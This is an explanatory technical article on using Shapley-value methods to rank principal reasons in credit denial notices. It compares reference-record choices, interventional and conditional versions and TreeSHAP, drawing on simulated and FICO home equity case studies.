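Baseline Shapley measures the slope of one feature halfway between the two records' values of the other. This can produce a surprising reason, as it does in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated data. In their formula, a young file changes the log-odds by about 0.6 − 3.4u, where u is utilization, so at 53 percent utilization it lowers them by 1.2. One declined applicant had 53 percent utilization and an oldest account more than 24 years old. The lender compared this applicant with 50 passing applicants who had the same average utilization but whose oldest accounts averaged under seven years. Against this group, the applicant's long history added 0.40 to the gap. That share accurately reflects the simulated formula, but an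 applicant who saw "length of credit history" on a notice would naturally assume that their history was too short.

### The case study

Nair and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers. They took the distribution of each feature from credit bureau data, but simulated the correlations between features and the features' relationship with default. The ten features covered balances, utilization, credit age, delinquency and inquiries, and the outcome was default within 18 months.

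They fitted a neural network with monotonic constraints, so that predicted risk could only fall as credit age increased and only rise with the three delinquency measures and two inquiry counts. They compared it with an unconstrained network on AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. The constrained network scored 0.797 on test data and the unconstrained one 0.787, so the constraints did not reduce accuracy here.

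The cutoff was a 25 percent probability of default. The reference record was set to the 75th percentile of each feature, which gave it a default probability of 1.6 percent. The researchers explained two denials, for applicants with default probabilities of 29.4 and 85.8 percent. Because several of the ten features were highly correlated, they also combined the features into five groups and calculated a joint share for each group.

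| Group | Share for the 29.4% applicant | Share for the 85.8% applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Credit age | 1.93 | 1.79 |
| Inquiries | 1.17 | 0 |
| Delinquency | 0 | 4.48 |
| Balance | 0.13 | −0.33 |
| Utilization | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Total gap in log-odds | 3.24 | 5.91 |

The reasons for the first denial are credit age and inquiries, and the reasons for the second are delinquency and credit age. Grouping makes the second explanation more useful. When every feature was counted separately, the second, riskier applicant's delinquency measures received 1.85, 1.71 and 0.98, and credit age received 1.57, so three of the reasons in a four-reason notice would have been about late payments.

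The figures also show that the network had more complicated interactions than its standard diagnostics suggested. The plots highlight two interacting pairs, one of utilization measures and one of debt measures, and both pairs fall within a single group. But for the riskier applicant, grouping raised the share of credit age from 1.57 to 1.79, even though credit age was in a group by itself. Joint effects of pairs cannot cause this, because credit age gets half of any such effect with or without grouping. A joint effect of credit age and two delinquency measures can, because credit age gets a third of it if all three features count separately and half if the delinquency measures count as one. The network must therefore have had joint effects of three or more features for this applicant, which plots that average over many customers can easily miss.

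Two hand-picked applicants are enough to illustrate the procedure but not to test it. The reasons look sensible, but Nair and colleagues had no independent ranking to compare them with.

### Later work on the same method

The paper started a line of work on explaining credit denials with baseline Shapley. Wells Fargo's patent application for the procedure was public by 2024. In September 2026, Agus Sudjianto, one of the original researchers, wrote two working manuscripts that extend the procedure to boosted trees and to neural networks that use monthly payment histories. The original paper had raised concerns about trees because their scores jump at each split, so two nearly identical applicants can get noticeably different scores.

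Sudjianto and Burakov's October 2026 paper also uses boosted trees. It replaces the single reference with a sample of passing applicants, calculates baseline Shapley values against each one and averages the results. With 50 references per applicant, delinquency was the top reason for 57 percent of simulated denials and revolving credit (balance, limit and utilization together) for 26 percent. On real home equity credit records released by the scoring company FICO, with the researchers' own approval cutoff, delinquency was the top reason for 39 percent of denials and revolving credit for 32 percent.

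Sudjianto and Burakov wrote the formula for default in their simulation, so they could compare explanations of the fitted model with explanations of the true formula, a check that Nair and colleagues did not make. The top reason was the same in both explanations for 93 percent of declined applicants, which is good evidence that the trees had learned the formula well. However, the researchers divided joint effects equally in both cases, so the agreement can't show whether equal division is the right rule.

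### Equal shares and principal reasons

Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which equal division produces a questionable notice. A short credit history and high utilization add 4 to the log-odds, but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The declined applicant has all four problems.

| Factor | Baseline Shapley share | Drop in log-odds if corrected alone |
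|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 9.5 | 13.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. But correcting history or utilization would lower the score more than correcting either of the named factors. If the credit bureau had reported the wrong utilization, the applicant would have no reason to check it, which defeats one of the purposes of the notice.

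The argument for the Shapley ranking is that it counts the joint effect only once. The gap between the applicant and the reference is 9.5, but the drops in the last column add up to 13.5 because the joint effect of 4 appears under both history and utilization. Ranking by those drops would fill the notice with these two factors. An applicant who corrected both would lower the log-odds by 4, compared with 5.5 from correcting delinquency and inquiries. The most useful pair is not at the top of either ranking. Correcting utilization and delinquency would lower the log-odds by 7, because correcting utilization alone removes the whole joint effect.

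Shanklin and colleagues do not propose replacing Shapley shares with single-factor effects, because single-factor effects fail in the "either is enough" pattern. If either of two factors triggers a penalty of 4 and the applicant has both, each factor has a single-factor effect of zero, and the notice omits a penalty larger than any other item. Baseline Shapley gives each factor 2, which keeps both in the ranking, but history and utilization also get 2 each in the table. The applicant therefore can't tell from the share alone whether correcting one factor would remove the whole effect or none of it.

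The choice depends partly on what "principal reason" means. If it means a factor with a large share of responsibility for the score difference, the Shapley ranking fits well, but Shanklin and colleagues point out that the regulation doesn't require this reading. A notice lists factors without amounts, so the applicant never sees whether the shares add up. The official commentary doesn't explain how to rank factors that matter only in combination. Shanklin and colleagues think a lender that uses the Shapley ranking still has to justify putting shares of the score difference ahead of the applicant's interest in finding consequential errors.

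A notice with the usual four reasons would include every factor in this example. But the problem can return when more features interact, because each gets a smaller share of the joint effect. If four factors add 6 only when all are present, each gets 1.5, and four unrelated factors worth 1.6 each would fill the notice, even though correcting any one of the omitted factors would lower the log-odds by 6. A lender can look for such cases without extra model evaluations, because baseline Shapley already scores the applicant's record with each factor replaced on its own. If the drop in that score differs from the factor's share, the factor is part of a joint effect.

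## Choosing whom a declined applicant is compared with

A feature's share of a score difference depends on the reference as well as the applicant. A lender that changes the reference can therefore get different reasons for the same denial, even though the model and the applicant's record stay the same.

This happens even with a scorecard. The applicant in the earlier example earned 20 points for payment history, 15 for utilization and 30 for file age, while passing applicants averaged 50, 40 and 35. Suppose the averages for all applicants are 38, 36 and 32, and the maximum possible scores are 55, 60 and 80.

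| Feature | Shortfall from passing average | Shortfall from average of all applicants | Shortfall from maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 18 | 35 |
| Utilization | 25 | 21 | 45 |
| File age | 5 | 2 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 41 | 130 |

Each reference gives a different top reason, and comparing with the maximum ranks the reasons in exactly the reverse order from comparing with passing applicants. File age moves from last to first because applicants usually earn far less than the 80 points available for it. The average passing applicant is 45 points short of the maximum on file age, 20 on utilization and 5 on payment history, so file age would be the top reason even for a typical approved applicant.

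In a scorecard, switching the reference from the passing average to the maximum adds 5, 20 and 45 points to every applicant's three shortfalls, so the effect is easy to predict. In a model with interactions, the amounts vary from one applicant to the next.

### How the reference changes the effect of a feature

Take the earlier model with two yes-or-no features, in which an applicant with a short history and high utilization has log-odds of 1. If the lender declines everyone above a 20 percent risk of default, the other three combinations all pass, so any of them could be the reference. Baseline Shapley, which averages over the orders in which the features can change, gives these shares:

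| Reference | Total gap | Share of short history | Share of high utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long history, low utilization | 4 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| Long history, high utilization | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Short history, low utilization | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |

An additive scorecard would also produce the zeros, because a feature gets no share when the applicant and the reference have the same value. But it would give short history the same share against the first two references, since both have a long history. Here the share rises from 1.75 to 3, because a short history adds 3 to the log-odds of someone with high utilization and only 0.5 to those of someone with low utilization. Baseline Shapley averages the two effects against the first reference and uses only the larger one against the second, which has high utilization like the applicant.

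The formula that Nair and colleagues derived for a linear model with a product term shows the same dependence. If the reference's value of the second feature rises by one unit, the first feature's share changes by half the product of b₁₂ and the difference between the applicant's and the reference's values of the first feature. A lender that chooses a reference for its utilization therefore also affects how much file age or delinquency counts.

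### One reference record or many

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) connects Shapley values to a finding from the social sciences that people explain an event by contrasting it with something that did not happen. The obvious contrast for a declined applicant is approval, but applicants can qualify in many ways, and a lender can compare the applicant with one approved record or a group of them.

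Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, showed that several published Shapley methods perform the same calculation and differ only in their references. Each method's result is the average of the explanations against the individual reference records. Because it is an average, a lender can put a confidence interval around each share and check whether a sample of 50 references is large enough to separate the fourth reason from the fifth.

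In one of their examples, a moving company's model recommends a candidate only if he is male and a good lifter. Ninety percent of candidates are male and half are good lifters. For a man who lifts well, a comparison with the actual candidates attributes 0.05 of the score to sex and 0.45 to lifting. If he is instead compared with a group in which every combination of the two features is equally common, each feature gets 0.375. The model treats the two features identically, but sex gets a small share in the first comparison because most of the candidates are also male. Similarly, comparing a declined applicant with all credit applicants can understate the effect of a problem that most of them share.

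A lender that compares an applicant with a group also has to decide whether to average the explanations or the records. Suppose utilization contributes 2.5u² to the log-odds, the applicant's utilization is 80 percent, and two references are at 0 and 60 percent. The applicant's utilization adds 1.6 compared with the first reference and 0.7 compared with the second, for an average share of 1.15. If the lender first averages the references into one record at 30 percent utilization, the share is 1.375. Averaging records can also produce a combination of values that no real applicant has.

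A lender may leave this choice to a default software setting. SHAP fills in missing values from a background dataset, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that changing this dataset changes the quantity SHAP estimates. According to FinRegLab, many SHAP tools draw a random or unweighted sample from the data used to build the model unless the lender specifies otherwise. This sample may not represent either approved applicants or all applicants, because lenders usually observe repayment only for people who received credit, often under an earlier approval policy.

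### Near-passing, approved and all applicants

The first example method in CFPB commentary compares a declined applicant with applicants who scored at or slightly above the minimum passing score. A lender can extend this method to a model with interactions by averaging baseline Shapley values over those applicants. If the model is additive, the averages exactly equal the shortfalls computed by the CFPB's method.

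Shanklin and colleagues also favor a reference near the cutoff. They argue that a notice should explain why the lender declined the application instead of approving it, and that applicants learn more from a comparison with the standard they missed. If the reference is far above the cutoff, the explanation also includes the difference between an adequate record and an excellent one.

That addition can be large. In the Wells Fargo case study, the first applicant missed the cutoff by only 0.22 in log-odds, but the researchers divided a gap of 3.24 among the features. Nearly all of that gap was between the cutoff and a much stronger record. The researchers assigned credit age alone almost nine times the improvement the applicant needed, though it may still have been the right first reason.

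However, people who barely qualify have weaknesses of their own. If many of them have high utilization, a declined applicant's high utilization may get a small share even though it raised the score. The group may also be small, and it changes whenever the lender moves the cutoff, so the same model could give two applicants with identical records different reasons a month apart.

FinRegLab reports that many lenders instead select their references from all approved applicants. This gives them a larger group and still contrasts denial with approval, but strong applicants raise the average. In the scorecard, passing applicants average 125 points although the cutoff is 110, so each shortfall again includes points that weren't needed for approval.

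The CFPB's second example method compares the declined applicant with all applicants, and FinRegLab reports that some lenders use this "through the door" population. The averages do not depend on the cutoff, and the commentary allows lenders to calculate them either while developing the scoring system or while using it. But the average of all applicants is a poor guide to what it takes to qualify. In the scorecard it is 106 points, which is below the cutoff. The lender would also decline someone with 108 points, even though that person is above average overall. The method could find individual factors on which this person was below average, but together the factors would not explain the denial.

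In the scorecard example, the two official methods give the same top two reasons in opposite order, so a notice with two reasons would name the same factors under either method.

### The maximum score

Some lenders rank factors by how far the applicant fell below the maximum achievable score. FinRegLab notes a practical advantage: lenders don't have to adjust the method when economic conditions or competition lead them to change the cutoff. Nair and colleagues say a similar practice is common, in which the reference is at or near the most favorable value of every feature. They suggest that percentiles such as the median are arguably more reasonable.

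Using the maximum is not one of the CFPB's two example methods. For the scorecard above, a lender could hardly show that the maximum gives substantially similar results, because it ranks file age first and both of the CFPB's methods rank it last. A lender could check how often the reasons differ by running one of the CFPB's methods on the same denials.

When features interact, the best value of one may also depend on the others. In the formula that Sudjianto and Burakov used to simulate credit records, a young file lowers risk if utilization is above about 18 percent and raises it below that, so no single best file age can be used as the maximum for every applicant. Monotonic constraints solve this problem for the features they cover. If risk can only rise with inquiries, for example, zero inquiries is always best.

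*Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) used "points below maximum" to generate reason codes from neural networks with and without monotonic constraints. The reasons were logical for the constrained networks and nonsensical for the unconstrained ones. The same contrast appeared with SHAP, so using the maximum as the reference cannot fully explain the nonsensical reasons.

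### The nearest record that would pass

A declined applicant can also be compared with the closest point on the decision boundary, which is reached by the smallest set of changes that would lead to approval. Nair and colleagues consider this the most favorable reference for the applicant. It keeps the gap to be explained as small as possible, but the boundary's exact position is uncertain because the model is fitted to data. Each applicant also gets a different reference, which a lender may find hard to explain to customers.

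"Closest" also requires a way to compare unlike changes, such as ten percentage points of utilization and two years of file age. The distance measure chosen can determine which features appear on the notice. Suppose delinquency adds 3 to an applicant's log-odds, inquiries add 2.5, and the applicant is 2 above the cutoff, so correcting either would be enough to pass. If the distance measure treats inquiries as easier to change, the nearest passing record may differ from the applicant only in inquiries. Delinquency then gets a share of zero, although it contributed more to the score.

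Nair and colleagues also mention a version that searches only among features the applicant can readily change. Its results would be useful advice, but using them as principal reasons is risky. If the applicant had a bankruptcy, the reference would have it too, so the bankruptcy would get no share. FinRegLab points out that lenders are not allowed to omit a bankruptcy that was a principal reason just because the applicant cannot change it.

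### Similar applicants who passed

A lender can also compare a declined applicant with approved applicants who have similar records. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) compares an example loan applicant, Ruth, with successful applicants who share her demographic characteristics. Ruth asked for more money than was usual in this group, but the amount slightly improved her chances. The length of the loan, about twice the group's average, reduced them considerably. If a shorter loan is impractical, Ruth can ask for a new comparison with successful applicants who took longer loans.

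This makes the explanation more relevant to Ruth's situation, but every feature the lender matches on loses its share. If a model penalized women and the lender compared each woman only with approved women, sex would contribute nothing to any explanation. In a US adverse action notice, demographic matching could therefore hide the discrimination the notices are supposed to discourage. Matching on credit features avoids this direct problem, but it still reduces the shares of the features that make the records similar.

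### An experiment with two reference policies

Sudjianto and Burakov tested how much the choice matters in the October 2026 simulation. They grouped the features into six blocks: revolving credit, delinquency, file age, credit seeking (inquiries and new accounts), installment debt and public records. They ran the experiment five times, each time with 300,000 newly simulated records and a cutoff that declined the riskiest 20 percent. They explained 400 denials in each run.

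All references came from applicants who had passed by no more than 0.3 in log-odds, a group of roughly 2,200 to 2,600 people per run. For the first policy, the researchers drew 50 people from this group at random for each declined applicant. For the second, they picked the 50 who most often fell into the same final groups as the applicant across the model's trees. These people resembled the applicant on the features the model used to separate records. Both policies are close to the CFPB's first example, since all the references barely passed.

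Switching from random to similar references changed the top reason for 32 percent of applicants. The median rank correlation between the two sets of shares was 0.67, where 1 means the same order, so the changes were often more than a swap between nearly tied top reasons.

Errors in the fitted model mattered much less than the choice of references. With the same references, the fitted model and the true formula gave different top reasons for only about 7 percent of applicants. Refitting the model with two other boosted-tree programs, LightGBM and CatBoost, changed the top reason for about 3 to 6 percent. A lender with an accurate model and an exact Shapley calculation could therefore still change the top reason for many applicants by changing the references.

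Much of this change doesn't appear in the totals across all applicants. With similar references, delinquency fell from 57 to 51 percent of top reasons, while revolving credit rose from 26 to 33 percent. Eleven percent of applicants switched from delinquency to revolving credit, but the totals changed less because 5 percent switched the other way. According to FinRegLab, some lenders track how often each reason appears to detect changes in a model or its applicants, but this check would show only a modest shift here.

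The 32 percent does not measure the effect of interactions alone, since changing the reference can change the top reason in a scorecard too. The figure could also differ for a real lender, whose model may have weaker interactions than the simulated formula.

### An applicant whose main reason changed

Sudjianto and Burakov describe in detail the applicant from the previous section whose long credit history added to the gap. This person also had an account at least 90 days past due, with the latest delinquency only a month old, and was using 53 percent of a $30,809 credit limit.

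| Block | Share against random references | Share against similar references |
|---|---|---|
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Delinquency | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| File age | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Credit seeking | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| Installment debt | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public record | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

Only 54 percent of the random references had any account 30 or more days past due, so the applicant's delinquency stood out. Delinquency's share of 1.87 is larger than the whole gap because other blocks counted in the applicant's favor. The random references used 53 percent of their credit on average, and revolving credit had almost no effect.

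All 50 similar references had a delinquency, and 40 percent had an account at least 90 days past due. But they used only 27 percent of their credit on average, so revolving credit became the top reason. The total gap barely changed because both groups scored just above the minimum needed to pass. People who pass despite a delinquency usually have to be stronger in some other way, such as using less of their credit, so matching on one weakness tends to move the explanation toward the applicant's other weaknesses.

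The two notices would differ in which reasons they list, as well as in their order. With random references, only delinquency and file age have positive shares, so the notice would not mention revolving credit. With similar references, revolving credit comes first and file age is not listed. Delinquency and revolving credit were both real weaknesses, because each raised the applicant's default risk given the rest of the record, as measured separately by conditional weight of evidence.

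The applicant's 294-month file counted against them because the simulated formula makes young files less risky at high utilization. How much it counted depended on the references. Under the formula, the share of file age against a single reference is

[τ(applicant) − τ(reference)] × [0.6 − 1.7 × (u(applicant) + u(reference))]

where u is utilization and τ is close to 1 for a young file and close to 0 for an old one. If the reference has a young file and also uses 53 percent of its credit, the first bracket is about −1 and the second about −1.2, so the applicant's long history adds 1.2 to the gap. If the reference has an old file too, the first bracket is close to zero and so is the share. The random references included enough young files to produce an average share of 0.46 under the true formula, or 0.40 in the fitted model. The similar references had oldest accounts averaging 181 months,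 and the share almost vanished.

Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because it had the largest shift among the applicants in one run whose top reason changed from delinquency to revolving credit. It shows how far the shares can move, but the 32 percent figure is the better guide to how often the top reason changes.

Neither policy is clearly wrong. Random references show how the applicant differs from people who barely qualified, while similar references show what separated the applicant from people with comparable problems who passed. The first is closer to the official example, which does not mention matching. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier research warning that ambiguity can let companies choose explanations that are hard to contest. A lender could reduce that risk by choosing one policy in advance and applying it to every denial, so that no one can select references to avoid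 giving an awkward reason.

### Results on home equity records

The FICO home equity data contained 9,443 usable records. Sudjianto and Burakov set a cutoff that approved half of the applicants, repeated the analysis on ten random splits of the data, and compared each declined applicant with 30 people who had barely passed. Delinquency and revolving credit were again the most common top reasons, but file age was the top reason for 20 percent of denials, versus 5 percent in the simulation.

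They did not report a switch of reference policy on the FICO data, so the 32 percent figure for changed top reasons comes only from simulated data. The FICO data would also have been a weak test. Only 45 to 76 people in each split had barely passed, so any 30 references would make up about 40 to 67 percent of that group, and the 30 most similar people could not differ much from 30 chosen at random. A small lender would have the same problem if it matched each declined applicant with similar people just above the cutoff.

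## Correlated features and unrealistic combinations of values

Credit features are often related. People who use most of their credit also tend to have more late payments, and the balance and limit on a card determine its utilization exactly. Shapley methods differ in how they handle these relationships. To score an applicant with some features "removed", a method has to replace those features' values, and the replacements may not be realistic in combination with the values it keeps.

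### Two ways to fill in a removed feature

Let T be the set of features that keep the applicant's values. The interventional version takes all the other values from reference records:

v(T) = average, over the references, of f(applicant's values in T, reference's values elsewhere)

With a single reference, this is baseline Shapley. The conditional version instead averages the scores of records that match the applicant on T:

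v(T) = average of f(X) over records X that have the applicant's values in T

The interventional version can create records that nobody could have. Suppose an applicant has a $9,000 balance on a $10,000 limit (90 percent utilization), and a reference record has a $2,000 balance on a $20,000 limit (10 percent utilization). If the model uses balance, limit and utilization as features, six of the eight possible combinations of their values are contradictory. One has a $2,000 balance on a $20,000 limit but 90 percent utilization.

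The conditional version avoids such records but is hard to calculate, because few people match an applicant on many features at once. Sundararajan and Najmi describe the case where nobody else in the data shares any of the applicant's exact values. The first known feature then identifies the applicant and gets the whole gap, so averaging over orders gives every feature an equal share, whatever the model does. Counting near matches helps, but the shares then depend on how near a match has to be. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) instead estimates the missing values with large models already trained on many other tables of data.

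The word "interventional" can mislead. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) explains that it refers to changing the model's inputs, without accounting for causes in the real world. Paying off a card lowers its utilization, but changing the balance in the model's input doesn't change the utilization field. In *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) calculate a third version that accounts for real-world effects. It requires a diagram of which features cause which others, which a lender would have to supply and defend.

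### A copy that the model ignores

If the features are independent, the interventional version with the whole population as its reference gives the same shares as the conditional version. The two differ most when one feature duplicates another. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a model whose score is the value of feature 1, either 0 or 1. Feature 2 always equals feature 1, and the model ignores it. Half the population has 1 on both features, so the average score is 0.5. For an applicant with 1 on both, the score is 1 and the gap to explain is 0.5.

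| Known features | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Feature 1 only | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the interventional column, learning feature 2 never changes the value, so feature 1 gets the whole gap. In the conditional column, learning feature 2 also reveals feature 1, so feature 2 adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. Its average is 0.25, half the gap.

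The dummy axiom, which gives zero to a feature that has no effect, still holds here because it applies to the function v rather than to the score. In the conditional version, v depends on feature 2 even though the score does not. Unused features also get nonzero shares when they are only partly correlated with the features the model uses. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of ten available features, and the conditional version gave nonzero shares to the other seven.

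Adding a copy of a feature can also change how the other reasons rank. Suppose utilization contributes 2 to the gap and inquiries, which are independent of utilization, contribute 1.5. If the lender adds a duplicate of utilization to the list of features to explain, the conditional version gives 1 to each copy, and inquiries become the top reason. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* proves a general version of this result and points out that two fairness audits of the same model could produce different figures only because one listed a redundant feature.

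### True to the model or true to the data

The dispute over which version to use dates from 2019 and 2020. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional version, but their software approximated it with the interventional one by assuming that features were independent. Janzing and colleagues argued that the interventional version was the correct one. They distinguished a person's actual characteristics from the numbers entered into an algorithm. Even if the characteristics are correlated, anyone can change one number and leave the rest alone. Since only the numbers cause the output, an explanation of the algorithm should measure the effect of changing them.

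Chen, Janizek and colleagues argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on the purpose. They fitted a logistic regression to loans from the lending site LendingClub and ranked each applicant's features by both versions. They then set the features to their average values one at a time, in ranked order. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted log-odds of default much faster. However, the test heavily favored that version, because in a linear model a feature's interventional share is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly the drop that the test measures.

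Their other experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes and fitted a model that tends to keep only one gene from a correlated group. The conditional version found more of the 40 because it gave credit to relevant genes that the model had dropped. A biologist would want this, since the model is only a tool for learning about the disease, but a declined applicant is asking about the lender's model itself.

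Regulation B limits reasons to factors that the scoring system actually scored, so the interventional version fits it better. With the conditional version, a lender could cite a field that the model never received. Restricting the explanation to the model's inputs would prevent this, but an input with almost no effect on the score could still receive a large share of the attribution because it is correlated with an influential input.

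The conditional version could still be useful in a fair-lending review. Chen and colleagues note that a model may depend on a sensitive trait through correlated features even if its developers left the trait out. The trait then gets a conditional share, which can alert the lender to the problem.

Researchers still disagree about which version of Shapley values to use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* calls the conditional version standard and omits the interventional one. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) combines the two by separating a feature's effect through the model from its association with other features. Sarpong and Commey describe a compromise that calculates interventional values but uses only realistic combinations of feature values. They recommend that anyone who reports Shapley values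 state which version they used. A lender that documents its method only as "SHAP" has not specified the version.

### Why scores for impossible records are unreliable

Interventional shares accurately describe the model's formula, but part of that formula may be arbitrary. Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on the records in the data, so it does little to control the scores of combinations that never occur. For example, if two features are always equal, these three models give every real person the same score:

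2x₁, x₁ + x₂, and 5x₁ − 3x₂

The gap between an applicant who has 1 on both features and a reference who has 0 on both is 2 in each model, but the interventional shares are 2 and 0 in the first, 1 and 1 in the second, and 5 and −3 in the third. No amount of data on real people could determine which model is right. The conditional version would divide the gap equally in all three cases.

Nonlinear models can differ from one another in many more ways than linear models can where there are no data. Suppose a tree splits on whether utilization is above 70 percent and then on whether the limit is above $15,000. Everyone in the training data who meets both conditions owes more than $10,500. The hybrid with a $2,000 balance, a $20,000 limit and 90 percent utilization also meets both, so the tree scores it like people who owe at least five times as much. A neural network would extend its fitted curves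 to the same hybrid and might give it a very different score.

Someone could also exploit this weakness. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* describes how Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated on a protected trait when scoring realistic records but behaved differently on the artificial records that a SHAP method creates. The explanations therefore made the models look fair. This undermines the notices' purpose of discouraging discrimination, although building such a model would take a lender some effort.

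The damage depends on how unrealistic the hybrids are. Sudjianto and Burakov could measure the model's error on hybrids in their simulation because their formula gives the true log-odds for any record. Their boosted trees had a root mean squared error in log-odds of 0.20 to 0.23 on ordinary test records, 0.23 to 0.30 on declined applicants and 0.24 to 0.27 on hybrids. The model was therefore no less accurate on hybrids than on declined applicants. But the researchers swapped balance, limit and utilization together as a block, so these three fields were always consistent with each other. They did not check whether combinations of different blocks were plausible, and a lender that swaps every field separately could see much larger errors.

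### How TreeSHAP works

TreeSHAP is a fast way to calculate Shapley values for tree models. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, introduced the variant now known as path-dependent. It needs no reference records, because it uses counts of the training records that passed through each branch. To find v(T) for one tree, it works as follows:

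1. Start at the top of the tree.
2. If a split uses a feature in T, follow the applicant's branch.
3. If it uses any other feature, follow both branches and weight each by the fraction of training records that took it.
4. Multiply the value of each final group by the weights along its path, and add up the results.

The Shapley formula then turns these values into shares, and a feature's share for the whole model is the sum of its shares across the trees. Doing this separately for every subset T would take far too long, since 100 features have about 10³⁰ subsets. TreeSHAP goes down each path once and tracks the proportion of subsets of each size that would reach each final group. It needs the sizes because the Shapley weights depend on them. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

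The path-dependent variant was meant to approximate the conditional version. But *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) points out that its branch weights implicitly assume that the features in the splits are independent of the others. The results can therefore depend on how the tree arranges its splits. The earlier model of short history and high utilization shows how much this can matter. Suppose 40 out of 100 people have both features, 40 have neither, and 10 have each feature alone. The average log-odds are −1.25. An applicant with both features has log-odds of 1, which is a gap of 2.25 from the average.

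One tree could split on history and then on utilization, and another could split in the reverse order but give each person the same score. In the first tree, if only history is known, TreeSHAP follows the short-history branch and gives the high-utilization group a weight of 40/50. The value is 0.3, which is the true conditional average. If only utilization is known, TreeSHAP weights the two history branches equally, although 40 of the 50 people with high utilization have a short history. The value is −0.5, while the true conditional average is 0.4.

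| Method | Short history | High utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional, all 100 people as references | 1 | 1.25 |
| Conditional | 1.075 | 1.175 |
| Path-dependent, history split first | 1.525 | 0.725 |
| Path-dependent, utilization split first | 0.55 | 1.7 |

The path-dependent variant gives the larger share to whichever feature the tree splits on first, even though the order of the splits doesn't affect anyone's score. The other two methods give the same shares for both trees.

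The interventional variant of TreeSHAP sends the applicant and a reference down each tree together. Where both would take the same branch, it follows that branch. Where they would part, it follows both and records which feature separated them. Each final group it reaches therefore requires certain features from the applicant, say a of them, and certain features from the reference, say b. If the group's value is V, each of the a features gets

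V × (a − 1)! × b! / (a + b)!

and each of the b features gets

−V × a! × (b − 1)! / (a + b)!

For the applicant with both features and a reference with neither, the four final groups have values of 1, −2.5, −2 and −3. Short history gets 0.5 − 1.25 + 1 + 1.5 = 1.75, and high utilization gets the remaining 2.25 of the gap. These equal the baseline Shapley values calculated earlier. TreeSHAP repeats this calculation for every tree and reference, adds up the shares over the trees and averages them over the references.

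FinRegLab reports that lenders often apply the interventional variant to XGBoost models, because research suggests that it explains trees more accurately than faster default methods. It also lets the lender choose the references, such as applicants who barely passed, whereas the path-dependent variant always uses the training data. Neither variant gives a share to a feature that the trees never use, so this property is not a reason to prefer the interventional one.

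The interventional variant still creates impossible records, and FinRegLab lists the unrealistic assumption that features are uncorrelated among the criticisms of SHAP. Some lenders have begun using Owen values, a form of Shapley value for grouped features, to deal with correlated features. A lender could also swap related fields as a block, but adding up the fields' ordinary TreeSHAP values generally would not give the block's share.

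### Conditional weight of evidence

Sudjianto and Burakov designed a measure to be true to the data. It builds on weight of evidence, which scorecard developers use to measure how strongly a category is associated with default. If 30 percent of defaulters and 10 percent of non-defaulters fall into a category, its weight of evidence is the logarithm of 3, or 1.10. Everyone in the category gets the same value, regardless of the other information in their file.

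Conditional weight of evidence measures what a feature, or a block of related features, adds to the rest of one applicant's record:

W = log-odds of default given the whole record − log-odds of default given the record without the block

Suppose that people whose records otherwise match the applicant's have an average default risk of 10 percent, and that learning the applicant's use of revolving credit raises the estimate to 20 percent. The odds rise from 0.11 to 0.25, a factor of 2.25, so revolving credit contributes log(2.25) = 0.81 units of evidence. The calculation compares the applicant's risk with that average, without assuming that the applicant has no debt.

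The calculation averages probabilities before converting them to log-odds, which gives a different result from averaging the log-odds directly. If half of a group has log-odds of 0 and the other half has log-odds of 4, the average log-odds are 2, but the average probability corresponds to log-odds of 1.05.

These values need not add up to the total evidence in the record, which is the difference between the applicant's log-odds and those of the population's overall default rate. Sudjianto and Burakov prove this with two cases:

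- **Redundancy.** Two copies of the same delinquency indicator each have zero evidence, because either one reveals the other, although the delinquency is informative.
- **Synergy.** Two independent yes-or-no fields are each equally likely to be yes or no. The risk is, for example, 20 percent if they differ and 5 percent if they match. Anyone who knows only one field can do no better than the overall rate of 12.5 percent. For a person whose fields differ, each field therefore supplies the full 0.56 units of evidence, and the sum is 1.12, twice the total.

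Averaging over the orders in which the blocks become known makes the values add up to the total evidence, and the two copies get half each, as in the conditional version of the duplicate-feature case. In the simulation, the unaveraged values fell short of the total by more than 0.05 for 75 to 81 percent of declined applicants and exceeded it by more than 0.05 for 15 to 21 percent. These percentages do not measure how common redundancy and synergy are, because the direction of the discrepancy also depends on whether the total evidence is positive or negative and on how several blocks combine.

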